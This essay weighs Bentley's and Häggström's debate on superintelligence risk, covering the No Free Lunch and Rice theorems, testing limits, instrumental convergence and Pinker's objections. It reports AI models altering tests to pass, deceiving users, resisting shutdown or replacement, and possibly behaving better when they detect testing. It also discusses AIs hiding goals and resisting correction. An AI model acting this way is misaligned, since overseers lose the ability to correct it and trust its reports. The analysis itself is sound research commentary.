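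It is difficult to show that the essays affected the Parliament's work, and there is no evidence comparable to that for the 2016 study of cyber-physical systems. This is not very surprising, since no committee had asked for the essays and they were not tied to a bill. STOA continued with the subject, as Boucher and Lawrie had promised after the workshop. *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), its next long treatment of AI in general, had a single author. It covered both current and speculative techniques and set out a wide range of policy options.

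## Why did Peter Bentley call superintelligence a myth, and do the reasons hold?

Peter Bentley works on evolutionary computation, in which programs improve through random variation and selection, and on artificial life, the simulation of living things in software. In 2018 he was also chief technology officer of an AI company. He draws on this background in his essay, viewing intelligence partly as a biologist might, as something organisms acquire only with great difficulty, and partly as an engineer would, knowing how long it takes to get a program to work.

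Bentley distinguishes real AI from the fictional kind that becomes superintelligent and kills everyone. Real AI, he writes, consists of hundreds of types of specialised software, such as speech recognisers, bank fraud detectors and police number-plate readers. He compares these to the gears and springs in a machine, where a loose spring may stop the machine working but cannot turn into a killer robot. He attributes three myths about the fictional kind to commentators, naming only Häggström, and answers each myth with a "law".

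| Myth | Bentley's law | His conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that modifies itself will become superintelligent | Intelligence grows only under challenge | No AI will run away from human control |
| With enough neurons, computers or memory, an AI will be cleverer than people | Intelligence needs the right structure | Every new kind of challenge needs a new design |
| Computers double in speed every 18 months, so AI will become exponentially cleverer | Intelligence needs exhaustive testing | Testing slows progress more and more, and may set a practical limit |

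Bentley describes the laws as a simplified summary of decades of research. They are rules of thumb, though he cites theorems to support the second.

### Intelligence under challenge

Most organisms survive without a brain. According to Bentley, the few that evolved complex brains did so because their future depended on solving varied and unpredictable problems. By the same reasoning, he argues that a number-plate reader allowed to rewrite its own code would not become cleverer, because it only ever has to read number plates. To become generally intelligent, it would need a constant supply of harder and more varied problems, and a reward for solving them.

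This is a good argument against an AI becoming superintelligent by accident, but a poor one against a company deliberately supplying the problems and rewards that would make it so. Bentley concludes that AI will become only as intelligent as people encourage or force it to be, but several companies want to push it as far as it will go. They are using the method the law describes, and nothing in the law shows that they can't reach their goal.

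People do not have to devise every challenge themselves, either. In October 2017, the month of the Brussels workshop, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. In *Quickies*, a blog post from that December, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed this among the results that had made him take the risks of AI more seriously. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the same kind of training is much harder to set up for running a company or doing biology.

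Bentley's own field also gives some reason to doubt that programs develop only as their designers intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), which he wrote with dozens of others, collects cases of evolving programs that did well on their designers' measure of success in ways nobody had wanted. In one case, researchers rewarded simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve legs, and got tall towers that fell over. In the 2018 essay, by contrast, Bentley expects advanced AI to fit human needs as closely as cats and dogs do, and sees no evidence that a superintelligence would wish to harm anyone. Häggström argues against this in his essay, based on the goals such a machine would have.

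### The No Free Lunch theorem

Bentley's second law is that the arrangement of neurons matters more than their number. Seeing, moving and remembering each require a different structure in the brain, and he thinks AI likewise needs a new algorithm for each new problem. His main mathematical support is the No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved another for search and optimisation in 1997.

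The machine-learning version concerns rules that use some labelled examples to predict the labels of others. If every possible way of labelling the examples is equally likely, all such rules, however sophisticated, are equally accurate on average on the unseen examples.

To see why, suppose a program has to predict whether an unknown solid melts at a low, a medium and a high temperature. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the three temperatures yes or no. The program sees the labels for the low and medium temperatures and guesses the label for the high one. One rule is to repeat the medium temperature's label, and another is to reverse it.

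| Low | Medium | High | "Repeat" rule | "Reverse" rule | Physically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Yes |

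Each rule is right in four of the eight rows, and no other rule can do better. Exactly two rows match any given pair of first and second labels, and those rows have opposite third labels, so any guess about the third is right in only one of them.

Häggström replied in his review of March 2018 that the theorem is "an utter triviality". He summarizes it as the claim that if the world has no structure, nothing works better than brute force. The real world has structure, so the theorem does not apply. In the example, a solid that melts at one temperature also melts at every higher one, which rules out four of the eight rows. Among the remaining four, the "repeat" rule is right three times and the "reverse" rule once, so a program that had learned this pattern would have a good reason to choose "repeat".

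Häggström had written a paper on the theorem about ten years earlier, after the creationist William Dembski used it to argue that evolution could not work. He thought Bentley was misusing it in the same way to argue against superintelligence. Aaronson had made the same complaint about another essay, in which the AI researcher François Chollet cited the theorem to argue that an explosion of machine intelligence was impossible.

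Häggström and Aaronson are right about this. The theorem does show that a learner has to make some assumptions about the world, because without any it can only guess. But speech and driving do not necessarily need different assumptions. Whether they do depends on how much the two problems have in common, which only experiments can show.

Bentley also makes a more modest claim, that the *most effective* intelligence for a problem is one designed for that problem. This is often true. A dedicated chess program, for example, beats any general-purpose model at chess. But a superintelligence would only have to outperform humans, not every specialised program that anyone could write.

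The theorem also applies to human brains, which nevertheless learn chess, driving and accountancy. Bentley explains this by saying that the brain combines a great many specialised structures. If so, a machine could presumably do the same, and his objection becomes that nobody in 2018 knew how to build such a machine. That was a fair description of the research at the time, but it is a much weaker objection than a mathematical limit.

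### Rice's theorem

Bentley also cites a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers properties that depend only on the output a program gives for each input, such as "never gives a wrong answer". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has the property.

Bentley infers from this that one algorithm can never debug another perfectly. An AI that rewrote itself could not tell whether the change worked in all cases without running tests, so self-improvement would be as slow as any other engineering.

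The inference goes too far. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for *every* program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. In 2009, for example, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. An AI could in principle restrict itself to changes it could prove safe.

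Testing would not give Bentley certainty anyway, because no finite number of tests can show that a program works for infinitely many inputs. Human programmers face the same limit and still improve their software. A self-modifying AI would not need certainty either, as long as its changes helped more often than they hurt and it could undo the bad ones.

Bentley is more convincing about everyday practice. Nobody can write an exact specification of "intelligent behaviour", so it is impossible to prove that a large neural network meets it. Developers have to run the system and see what it does.

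### How much testing is enough?

The third law is the most interesting of the three because testing really is slow and expensive. Bentley asks readers to imagine an AI that sorts objects into two classes by colour. If it can recognise ten colours, it has ten kinds of object to get right. If it can also distinguish ten shades, there are 10 × 10 = 100 kinds, and with 100 features of ten values each, there are 10^100. If the AI is driving a car and the two classes are "road" and "obstacle", a mistake could kill someone.

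Testing every case at a billion tests a second would take 10^91 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Bentley concludes that each small gain in intelligence may multiply the testing required. He compares this to the way an object becomes harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light.

Häggström answered that every engineering project relies on partial testing. He asked Bentley to work out how many cases the developers of Microsoft Word would have had to check to test the program fully, and how many pages it would take to print that number.

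The statistics support Häggström. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of the situations it meets, and testers choose *n* situations at random. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if a system passes about 3/*p* random tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

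The formula does not include the number of possible situations, so a system that could face 10^100 of them needs no more tests than one that could face a million, just as a pollster needs no bigger sample for a large country than for a small one. The number of tests needed depends on how reliable the system has to be, and it does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

In the English original, as Häggström quotes it, Bentley requires an AI to pass tests on "all likely permutations" of its problem, whereas the Spanish edition has all *possible* ones. The English version is more sensible, but it does not fit the 10^100 example, since most of those combinations would never occur on any road.

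Sampling has serious limits of its own, and some of them favour Bentley.

The first difficulty is rare disasters. Bentley mentions that Google had tested its driverless cars over 2,777,585 km by June 2016. Even if nothing had gone wrong over that distance, the same formula would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one per 930,000 km. American roads at the time had about one death per 140 million km. To show that its cars killed people no more often than human drivers did, Google would have needed about 420 million km without a death, roughly 150 times the distance it had covered.

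A sample also represents only the conditions in which testers collected it. Thousands of safe trips in dry California are little evidence of safety in Finnish snow. If developers update the software, the old results may no longer apply. Bentley recognises this and says AI systems that keep learning should be tested repeatedly, as pilots are.

Random tests are weakest against an opponent who deliberately looks for failures. An input that would turn up by chance once in a trillion years is dangerous if someone can find it and use it every day. Tests can also miss failures if the AI can tell when people are testing it and behaves better during the tests. This is one of the main reasons testing a very capable AI could be harder than testing a car.

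However, developers could still build an AI that nobody can test properly. Bentley's argument shows at most that such a system would be unreliable, which is close to what people who fear superintelligence say. He assumes that developers will wait until they have finished testing, and cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who could not see why anyone would install an AI on a large scale without a lot of tests. But in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT while warning that it sometimes gave wrong answers, and within months many millions of people were using it.

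Evolution is also a strange example for Bentley to use. He says it tested countless brains in every possible scenario over billions of years, but it produced general intelligence by testing them in only a sample of scenarios. People can learn to merge onto a motorway, for example, although no early human ever had to.

### One method for many tasks

In 2018 Bentley wrote that no existing AI, not even fashionable deep learning, could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, control a robot as it ran down a busy street, wash dishes and plan a company's investments. Developers therefore built a separate solution for each problem.

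Bentley's claim was already doubtful in 2018 if by "method" he meant a general technique. Deep learning trains networks with many layers by adjusting the strength of their connections, and developers were by then using it for speech recognition, Atari games and helping cars to recognise their surroundings. But if he meant that no single trained system could do all six things, he was right at the time.

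Much of this has changed. In 2022 DeepMind trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm, though it was mediocre at many of them. By late 2026 the leading general-purpose models could hold a spoken conversation, play video games, write software and draft an investment plan. Researchers have also adapted such models to drive cars and control robots. Bentley's claim holds up best for physical work. The cars that carry paying passengers still run on systems trained specifically for driving, and a robot that can run through a crowd and then do the washing-up is still a research project.

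Most of these systems use some form of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, four months before the workshop. Structure has mattered, as the second law says, but this one has worked for far more problems than Bentley expected, and training, rather than a human designer, adapts it to each of them.

Adding resources also achieved more than Bentley allowed. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost the same design as 2019's GPT-2 but over 100 times as many adjustable connections, and it was much better at picking up new tasks from a few examples. Häggström had called the third myth a straw man, because nobody serious, not even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, thought that computing power would be enough on its own. This is fair, but Bentley missed what Aaronson had noticed in 2017, that known methods had worked spectacularly well on a wide range of problems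 simply because people ran them on faster computers with more data. Aaronson said he did not know how much further this might go.

A more careful version of Bentley's view already existed. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a report by the APPG for Future Generations, a group of British parliamentarians, describes a meeting in July 2017 at which Edward Felten of Princeton University called narrow AI the most likely path. He expected a series of small shocks as machines took over one field after another, with humans still coordinating them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that deep learning was exciting because it could learn from raw data, so people no longer had to break each problem into parts and write rules for each one.

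Bostrom's point has held up better than Felten's forecast. But Felten said that the future of AI was uncertain, and his advice did not depend entirely on the forecast. He warned legislators, for instance, that people could lose control of machines by making them too complex and interconnected to understand or secure. Bentley did not allow for being wrong in this way when he told the Brussels audience that it was irrational even to conceive of superintelligence.

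### Speaking for AI developers

Bentley's complaint that the debate leaves out the people who build AI is partly justified. Developers know things that philosophers and politicians may not, such as how often a small improvement breaks something else. But this knowledge may not make them good at predicting AI's future. Häggström compared them to farmers, whom hardly anyone considers especially good at predicting the future of agriculture.

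Developers also disagreed among themselves. Aaronson wrote in 2017 that many of the AI researchers he trusted most, though not all, had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying". Surveys found the field divided too.

Two of the scientists who did most to develop deep learning have since become worried too. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and, according to Fortune (2023), told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be. Yoshua Bengio recalls in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that ChatGPT made him realise AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He already knew some of the arguments about AI safety but had not taken them seriously. Other leading developers still reject the danger. Hinton and Bengio's concern shows that the fear is not limited to outsiders, though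 it does not prove that the danger is real.

Bentley argues that people are terrible at predicting the future and that even world experts are almost always wrong. He cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1961 expected laboratories to produce something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Decades later, Bentley writes, researchers could barely get a robot to walk. Häggström pointed out that this did not make Bentley any less sure of his own prediction. Shannon's mistake is as much a reason to doubt confident claims that superintelligence will never arrive as it is to doubt confident dates for its arrival.

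Häggström's last objection is weaker. He claimed that Bentley was simply offended on behalf of hard-working colleagues, because Bentley ends the essay by asking readers to marvel at AI developers instead of fearing AI. Perhaps he was, but that wouldn't make his argument wrong.

### Certification and Bentley's later views

Bentley deserves credit for the practical part of his essay, which Häggström mostly ignores in his review. He wanted regulators to certify each use of AI that people's safety depends on. For driverless cars, he asked for new road-safety tests, a new driving test for owners, and a standard signal telling pedestrians that a car has detected them and they can cross. He noted that a car that hands back control is dangerous if the driver hasn't been trained to stay alert. These proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence is possible, and they are more specific than most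 of what MEPs put in their robotics resolution a year earlier. In 2022 the European Commission adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles, though there is no sign that Bentley's essay influenced them.

He worried that talk of superintelligence would distract people from this work, and that people would die as a result. But a parliament can certify cars and fund research on long-term risks at the same time, and both require much of the same expertise. Bentley also expected exaggerated claims to attract investment and stifling regulation, followed by disappointment and another "AI winter", a period of scarce funding like those AI has been through before.

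Bentley does not seem to have withdrawn his argument about superintelligence. His later popular writing suggests he is still sceptical about grand promises, at least about robots. In *The real reason big tech broke the promise of humanoid robots*, published in Science Focus, he recalls that much of the car industry had predicted fully autonomous vehicles by 2020 and says that almost every manufacturer has since given up. He thinks humanoid robots are harder still, and that their mass production is "well beyond the horizon".

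That prediction may prove too cautious. Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game* quotes a roboticist at the Chinese company UBTECH, who says the company sent more than 1,000 humanoids to factories in 2025. UBTECH calls this a mass delivery, but a car plant can make 1,000 cars in a day.

Bentley also published a popular history of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks*, in June 2024. Its last chapter, on the years since 2020, is called "Our Digital Children". According to the publisher's description on the e-book site Perlego, the book explains today's "extraordinary AIs that have more neurons than the human brain". In 2018 Bentley had warned readers not to be impressed by such comparisons. The description may not be in his own words, though, and it does not mention superintelligence.

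## How did Olle Häggström argue that superintelligence could be a catastrophe, and what did critics reply?

Olle Häggström argues mostly from general principles, whereas Bentley drew on his experience of building AI. Häggström's essay starts with two dangers that do not require superintelligence. AI may take over jobs faster than people can find new ones, and he thinks driverless vehicles could put millions of lorry, bus and taxi drivers out of work within perhaps 20 years. An arms race could also make autonomous weapons so cheap that terrorists and dictators get hold of them. Most of the essay, though, is about the danger of a superintelligence whose values do not match those of humans, which he admits is more speculative.

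Häggström illustrates the argument with a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom published in 2003. An AI runs a paperclip factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its engineers keep improving it until, more or less by accident, it gains the ability to improve itself and soon becomes a superintelligence. Its goal has not changed, so it turns the whole planet into paperclips, including the people, and then starts on the rest of the universe. Häggström knows of nobody who literally expects this. He uses the caricature to show that a catastrophe does not require a villain, or even a goal that sounds dangerous.

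As numbered premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and evolution probably did not find the most intelligent arrangement of matter possible.
2. A computer could in principle do what a more intelligent arrangement would do, and researchers may find the right program, possibly this century.
3. People could not control a superintelligence for long, so the future would depend on its goals.
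4. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
5. Whatever its final goal, it would probably try to survive, gather resources and stop people from changing that goal.
6. Goals that differ even slightly from human values could therefore be disastrous, and it is very hard to specify the right ones.

Häggström concludes that a catastrophe is plausible enough for people to start working out how to prevent it. Premises 1 and 2 are about whether superintelligence will come, which Bentley denied. The other four are about what it would do, and Steven Pinker disagreed with Häggström about that.

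Because the conclusion is modest, a critic cannot refute it just by showing that a premise is uncertain. But the uncertainty accumulates. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only 26%. At 50% each, the figure is under 2%. Häggström does not give his own estimate. Even 2% would be far more than any government would accept as the risk of a nuclear power station exploding, and a catastrophe from superintelligence would threaten all of humanity.

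### Will superintelligence come?

Häggström assumes that the mind arises from ordinary matter alone. Evolution produced the human brain without aiming at maximum intelligence, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing more intelligent were possible. For example, a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre.

Häggström relies on the Church–Turing thesis to extend his argument from brains to computers. The thesis is that a computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following definite rules. He needs a slightly stronger claim, that a computer can also simulate whatever physical processes make a brain intelligent. Most AI researchers assume this, but nobody has proved it.

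This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to build, as Häggström acknowledges. He lists several approaches that might work, including deep learning, programs that evolve, hand-written rules and detailed copies of the brain, but accepts that all of them may fail.

Häggström cites surveys on when machines would reach human level. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers, and Katja Grace and colleagues had asked a larger group a similar question. Grace's team has since repeated its survey, most recently in the autumn of 2023.

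| Survey | Replies | What machines would have to do | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 29 | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom's respondents also gave a median 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years.

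None of these dates is very reliable. When Grace's team asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for every *task*, though the two questions are nearly the same. The replies also predate three years of rapid progress, and researchers would probably give earlier dates today. Häggström thought it unwise to believe firmly that superintelligence was decades away, centuries away or never coming, and he warned readers not to assume that an uncertain date was a distant one.

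In a July 2021 blog post, Häggström went further and suggested that the debate had focused too much on general AI. He argued that the silly AI mistakes people often cite, such as a camera following a linesman's bald head instead of the football, are not good evidence that general AI is far off. "Common sense" tends to mean whatever humans still do better, so there will be such examples right up to the day general AI arrives. He also thought a machine might take power without matching humans at everything. His example was a program that solved Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, better than any human. It had apparently never learned what every beginner notices, that a box pushed into a corner stays there.

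### What would a superintelligence do?

Häggström expects that humanity's fate would depend more on a superintelligence's decisions than on our own, just as the fate of chimpanzees now depends more on human decisions than on theirs. Researchers have studied keeping a superintelligence "in a box", where it can communicate only through a narrow channel that people guard, and have mostly concluded that this would work for a short time at best.

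To predict what a superintelligence would do, Häggström uses what he calls Omohundro–Bostrom theory, after Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Bostrom set out and defended both parts of the theory in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means to a final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. It depends on defining intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever that goal is. On this definition, an AI that makes nothing but paperclips is not stupid, and only seems so to people because they want other things.

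The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for nearly every final goal. Häggström lists five:

- survival, since an AI that someone has switched off makes no paperclips
- more hardware and other resources
- better software and hardware for itself
- keeping its final goal
- hiding its goal or abilities until it can overcome human resistance, if its goal conflicts with human values

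Keeping the final goal is the most surprising item on the list, because people expect an intelligent machine to notice that its goal is silly. Suppose the paperclip AI considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It has not switched yet, so it still judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, and forests would matter to it only after the switch. If it predicts 10 trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and 10 million from becoming a conservationist, it keeps its goal.

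In symbols, with E for the expected number of paperclips, it switches only if

E(paperclips | switch) > E(paperclips | keep).

A more intelligent AI would estimate both sides more accurately, but it would still be comparing paperclips.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes one of the exceptions. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip AI, reads its code and gives it an ultimatum. If the paperclip AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. Changing its goal now leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip AI does so.

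The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine could not see that other things are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that changed its mind for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This answer is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser keeps its goal, so it is not evidence about whether the AIs that people actually build will have fixed goals.

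If they do, people will have to choose the goals well before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it will resist correction. Häggström divides AI alignment into the technical problem of how to get the intended goals into the machine and the ethical problem of what those goals should be and who decides. He considers both extremely difficult. He wanted work to start in 2018, even though superintelligence might be decades away, because alignment might take all of that time.

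### Pinker's objections

At the workshop, Pinker said that a machine with the goal of survival would do anything to achieve it, including destroying humanity. His solution was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström was disappointed, because only minutes earlier he had explained that nobody would need to give a machine this goal, since the machine could adopt survival as a means to almost any other goal.

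According to Häggström, Pinker restated his view in 2019. Pinker accepted that a machine designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc if it ignored people's wish not to become paperclips, but said this was exactly why no one would ever build one. In a passage that ArtsJournal reposted in *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls such a system "artificially stupid" and argues that people wrongly expect intelligence to bring a will to power because the two happen to occur together in humans.

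Häggström's argument does not require an AI to have a single goal or crave power. Pinker is right that no sensible company would sell a single-goal machine and that intelligence need not include a craving for power. But an AI without that craving might still work out that more power would help with its task, and an AI with a hundred carefully chosen goals might lack another that turns out to matter. The main disagreement is over whether developers would notice such an omission in time. Pinker expects them to, as engineers do with other products. However, engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by investigating crashes, and they could not learn this way from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

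Pinker's other arguments were weaker. He said that people who fear AI imagine it with a typically male psychology, when it might just as well have female traits such as compassion. Häggström answered that the distinction was barely more relevant to AI than to the next planet astronomers discover. Pinker also said that the Millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail when their calendars reached 2000, had not caused a global catastrophe. This example supports Häggström's argument better, since companies and governments had spent years fixing their software beforehand.

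On autonomous weapons, Pinker argued that only a madman would build a swarm of robots that finds and attacks people by recognising their faces, and that a madman could not succeed because modern engineering requires large teams. In his essay, Häggström replied that large teams had been building weapons of mass destruction for more than 70 years, starting with the Manhattan Project, and that Pinker's argument ignored how arms races work. Häggström is clearly right about this. In the war in Ukraine, ordinary engineers working for governments and companies have developed drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with their operators.

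Pinker's last objection was that people already have nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and one more global threat might make them give up on the future altogether. Häggström concedes that this may have some merit. But he argues that if the danger from AI is not real, nobody should waste time on it, whether or not the public feels overwhelmed. If it is real, Pinker is recommending that people ignore something that could kill them all. When nobody knows whether the danger is real, Häggström thinks that discussing the question openly and trying to find out best fits Pinker's own Enlightenment values.

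They also disagreed about what counts as scepticism. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker listed Stuart Russell among the AI experts who publicly doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he defended this by quoting Russell's remark that "there are reasons for optimism". But Russell took the danger very seriously, and had used those words to introduce a list of ways to avert it.

### Weak points in the theory

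Häggström soon began looking for flaws in the theory himself. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined objections to it from four directions. He found them "far from conclusive", but strong enough to call for caution about any prediction based on the theory. He also considered it the only framework available for predicting what a superintelligence would want.

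One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that some goals are incompatible with superintelligence. For instance, a superintelligent AI cannot achieve the goal of staying less intelligent than an average dog. The thesis therefore has exceptions, but they are contrived.

The physicist Max Tegmark raised a harder problem in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He starts from the idea that everything is an arrangement of elementary particles. People describe goals in everyday concepts, which may not correspond to anything in a more accurate picture of the world. Tegmark imagines an AI with the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven. If it then discovers that souls don't exist, it has to reinterpret its goal, and nobody can say how. This casts doubt on the prediction that an AI would keep its final goal, but it gives little reassurance that the AI would be safe.

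Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If this view is correct, a superintelligence might discover that killing people is wrong and stop wanting to do it. But knowing a moral truth might not change a machine's goals. An AI whose only goal is to win at Go could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still keep that goal. Häggström leaves the question open.

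The remaining objection is based on human beings, the only general intelligences anyone has studied. They often don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and they change their ambitions because of friends, books or boredom. *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk* (2019), a Philosophical Disquisitions interview with Häggström, also covers incoherent goals. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have no single quantity to maximise.

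In 2021 Müller, who had run the survey with Bostrom, and his fellow philosopher Michael Cannon argued that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control uses *general* intelligence, which includes reasoning about ethics, while the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence uses *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal. They argued that a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and reject the goal of making paperclips. They wrote that a Go-playing AI that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent should also be able to think that killing people is bad.

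Häggström agreed that the machine could consider this thought, but not that it would accept it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false. He compared it to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe. His reply works for a machine with a fixed goal that defines what it counts as good. Human motivation gives some reason to doubt that every intelligent machine would have such a goal, so the disagreement is about how AIs will acquire their goals, which the definition of intelligence cannot settle.

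Other philosophers have attacked instrumental convergence. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* is about an imaginary agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. Sia is no more likely than not to promote her own survival, improve her own mind or acquire resources. Random desires are as likely to favour a world without her as one with her. But she does tend to preserve her desires and to make choices that leave less to chance. The paper therefore undermines most of the usual list of instrumental goals, though it supports the one Häggström explained in most detail, preserving one's desires.

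Developers do not pick goals at random, though. They want AIs that finish long tasks, which requires the AIs to keep running. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions a later step in the argument. Power would be useful for many goals, but this does not establish that an AI would seek enough of it to endanger humanity, just as most people find money useful but do not rob banks.

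### Experiments with real systems

In 2018 no AI could plan well enough for anyone to test these ideas on it. By 2025 some could, and researchers inside and outside the AI companies have since run many experiments on language models that act as agents.

AI models have often been caught cheating. A model told to make a program pass its tests may alter the tests instead of fixing the program. This supports Häggström's claim that goals are hard to specify, since the developers were trying hard not to build a model that cheats. It also counts against Pinker's assumption that people can simply decide not to build such systems.

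Some models in simulated workplaces have also deceived their users, or interfered with an attempt to shut them down or replace them, when this helped them finish a task. Nobody had told them to protect themselves, so their behavior looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale.

These experiments are weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Researchers often designed the situation so that misbehaviour was the obvious way to succeed, and a small change in the instructions could make it much rarer or more common. The models had also learned from human writing that included stories about rogue AIs, so they may have been imitating those stories, or they may have detected that they were being tested. Nobody has found a model pursuing one fixed goal across all its work, as the paperclip AI does. Current models seem more like people in this respect, with mixed tendencies that vary with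 the situation. That may make them less single-minded but also harder to predict.

### A review by technology assessors

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who approach the subject from technology assessment, wanted to know what writers on existential risk from AI take for granted. All three work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which also runs TAB, the German parliament's assessment office. They found 233 publications in a database search in September 2024 and, after removing duplicates and off-topic papers, read 81, all peer-reviewed.

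Bareis and colleagues found three main faults. Many papers define AI by comparing it with people, and some assume that it will become conscious without explaining how. Many also put dates or percentages on events whose timing or probability nobody can calculate. One gives a 5% chance of general AI within the next few years. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look more objective than it is. Lastly, almost none of the papers discusses what AI depends on, such as chips, electricity, investors and governments, so AI seems to improve by itself in a world without politics.

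They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and states build and use AI, because any future AI will have to develop from these conditions. They also make a more careful version of Pinker's point about the public. Politicians have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future leaves them less time for others and for present harms such as biased policing and the power of large technology companies.

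Only some of these criticisms apply to Häggström. His argument does not depend on machine consciousness, and he avoids the older term "friendly AI" because it makes machines sound too human. He uses survey dates to show uncertainty, not to calculate a risk. But the criticism about missing conditions does apply, because his paperclip AI goes from running a factory to consuming the planet without anyone having to supply it with chips or power, and without any government or rival company getting in its way.

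Those conditions could make superintelligence either more or less likely. Thorstad, one of the few writers in the sample whom the reviewers praise, argues that shortages of resources and the laws of physics will slow AI's growth. But companies have responded to shortages of computing power by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Competition among these companies, and between the United States and China, is one of the main reasons they are in a hurry.

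The review also has weaknesses. Its authors left out books and blog posts because they expected peer-reviewed papers to be better argued, but much of the debate takes place there. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", which would miss many technical experiments, and they searched before most of the recent ones. It isn't surprising that the papers they included were speculative.

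They also write that close ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of US policy. This seems backwards. Andreessen has named "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress, and Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### Optimism and pessimism again

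Häggström had already begun to write more about politics. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024), he still regards optimism and pessimism as distortions if they go beyond the evidence. But since every judgement about AI is uncertain, he now asks which mistake would be worse. Too much optimism could lead to reckless decisions, and too much pessimism could make people give up.

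Häggström once thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, should be more restrained about his belief that humanity will probably not survive. He changed his mind because of a graph by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. It shows how hard alignment might be, on a scale that runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP, and finally to impossible. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so Häggström wants experts to report what they honestly believe. If Yudkowsky is right but plays down his view, a developer might release an AI that only looked safe in the laboratory. Häggström does think Yudkowsky is overconfident.

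Häggström then separates pessimism about solving alignment from pessimism about people agreeing not to build a dangerous AI. What people believe about alignment has very little effect on how hard it is, but an agreement depends on trust, and a country that is sure its rivals will race ahead has less reason to hold back. He therefore considers undue pessimism about cooperation much more dangerous.

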